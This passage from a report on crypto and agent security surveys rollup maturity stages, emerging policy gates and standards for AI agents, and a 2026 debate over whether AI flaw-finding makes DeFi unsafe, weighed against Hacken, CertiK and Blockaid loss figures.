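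According to Seidl's *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* (2026), only a handful of networks had reached Stage 1 by May 2026, and very few had reached Stage 2. A high stage doesn't mean the code is sound. L2BEAT points out in *The Stages Framework* (2025) that a team could easily launch a very unsafe Stage 2 network with an experimental proof system or unaudited contracts.

### Products and standards for agents

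No comparable scale exists for tool gates, and the products are new. AWS released a preview of AgentCore Policy on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025). It made the product generally available in 13 AWS regions three months later. In June 2026, AWS let customers' rules use the results of its content checks for problems such as harmful text and sensitive information (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

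Turnkey's signing service and Claude Code's sandbox enforce limits at different points, and a customer can't move rules from one product to the other.

Ethereum's standards are further along, though incomplete. EIP-7702, which lets ordinary accounts use smart account code, arrived with the Pectra upgrade in May 2025 (OpenZeppelin, 2026). It only connects an account to the code, and each wallet's developers decide what limits the code applies. Blockaid has already recorded thieves abusing the feature. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) reported in April that developers had committed to more work on account abstraction, the wider effort to let code control accounts, for the later Hegotá upgrade.

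Official work on AI agents is mostly at the consultation stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agents' identity and permissions by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the identity and permissions project may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards could work for agents. Neither project is binding, but such frameworks often influence regulators and buyers.

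The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for binding tokens to keys, RFC 9449, is finished but isn't specific to agents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, released a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list helps companies plan their defences but doesn't specify how a gate must behave.

### Does AI make established contracts unsafe?

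All these marks are based on the assumption that a long record is evidence of safety. Manuel Aráoz, who co-founded OpenZeppelin and left it in 2019, challenged that assumption in May 2026. He said he now considered all of DeFi (financial services that run on smart contracts) unsafe and was advising friends and family to withdraw even from long-standing services such as Aave and Compound. According to The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* (2026), he reasoned that coding agents have become superhuman at finding flaws, and that defenders must fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one.

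Marc Zeller, a former delegate in Aave's governance, called this "moronic" and said that less than 10% of DeFi's problems in the past year came from code. He blames bad settings, failing collateral and poor operational security, according to Protos' *Stake DAO hit by hack as DeFi security confidence hits new low*. The pseudonymous developer banteg accepts that one small mistake can be fatal, but points out that stolen keys, misused privileges and configuration errors dominate recent thefts. Aráoz replied that he had never meant only contract code, and that AI agents are just as good at finding those other weaknesses.

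Three sets of loss data bear on the dispute. The security firm CertiK published one in CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026), and iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* gives Hacken's figures for the third quarter:

| Source and period in 2026 | Total losses | Incidents due to code flaws | Share of losses due to code flaws | Largest cause by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacken, April–June | $764 million | 44 of 67 | 11% | Keys, signers and infrastructure (88%) |
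| CertiK, January–June | $1.32 billion | 204 of 344 | 12% | Compromised wallets (34%) |
| Hacken, July–September | $1.18 billion | 71 of 107 | 19% | Outside suppliers, development tools and missing patches (77%) |

Hacken's code category covers only smart contracts. The firms also classify the same thefts differently. CertiK names KelpDAO and Drift as the main wallet compromises, but the two lost $576 million together, more than the $445 million CertiK reports for the whole category. Blockaid attributes 74% of losses in the first half to operational failures, which is closer to Hacken's account.

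Zeller was roughly right about the money for the first half of the year, but wrong if he meant the number of attacks. Code flaws caused about 60% or more of the incidents in every row, though those incidents were much smaller on average.

The third quarter is harder to fit to his view. A flaw in an outside security product cost the exchange Bitget $387 million. A bug in the Liquid Network let someone create unbacked bitcoin tokens and withdraw $320 million, most of which came back. A flaw dating from 2021 in Coldcard's wallet devices weakened the keys they generated and led to losses of $115 million. These three cases make up 70% of the quarter's losses, and all of them began with faulty software other than an ordinary smart contract. At Coldcard, the software flaw also exposed the keys, so that case could be classed as a failure of either code or keys.

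Aráoz's claim about AI has less direct support. Hacken found no theft in the second quarter that investigators could firmly attribute to AI tools. This is weak evidence against him, because a finished attack looks much the same whether a person or an AI found the flaw. Attack counts are also inconclusive. Blockaid verified 212 incidents in the first half of 2026, about 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025, but CertiK counted 344, one fewer than a year earlier. According to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026), Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programmes, put DeFi's losses from exploits in 2026 at 74% below their 2022 peak.

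CertiK found that a growing share of code attacks hit contracts more than a year old, as Aráoz would predict. Neglect may explain part of this increase. The exchange Raydium had disabled deposits to some old contracts on its website, but anyone could still call the contracts directly. Hacken found that neither past audits nor a project's age predicted which projects attackers would exploit.

The Block reports that by November the Ethereum Foundation was describing AI as a more urgent risk than quantum computing, because models were finding flaws in working software faster than people could review them. The founders of Uniswap and Aave answer that defenders can use the same models. That helps projects that still maintain their code, but it does little for an abandoned contract or one that nobody can change.

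Past losses can't refute Aráoz's argument, which is a forecast, but they do suggest which controls are worth adding now. Uttam Singh, who works with developers at the blockchain company Alchemy, called for circuit breakers, timelocks, emergency councils and limits on how fast services accept new assets. A timelock on admin changes might have stopped the theft at Drift, but it would not have helped with the Liquid bug, which required no admin change. A withdrawal limit that no single key could lift might have reduced both losses.
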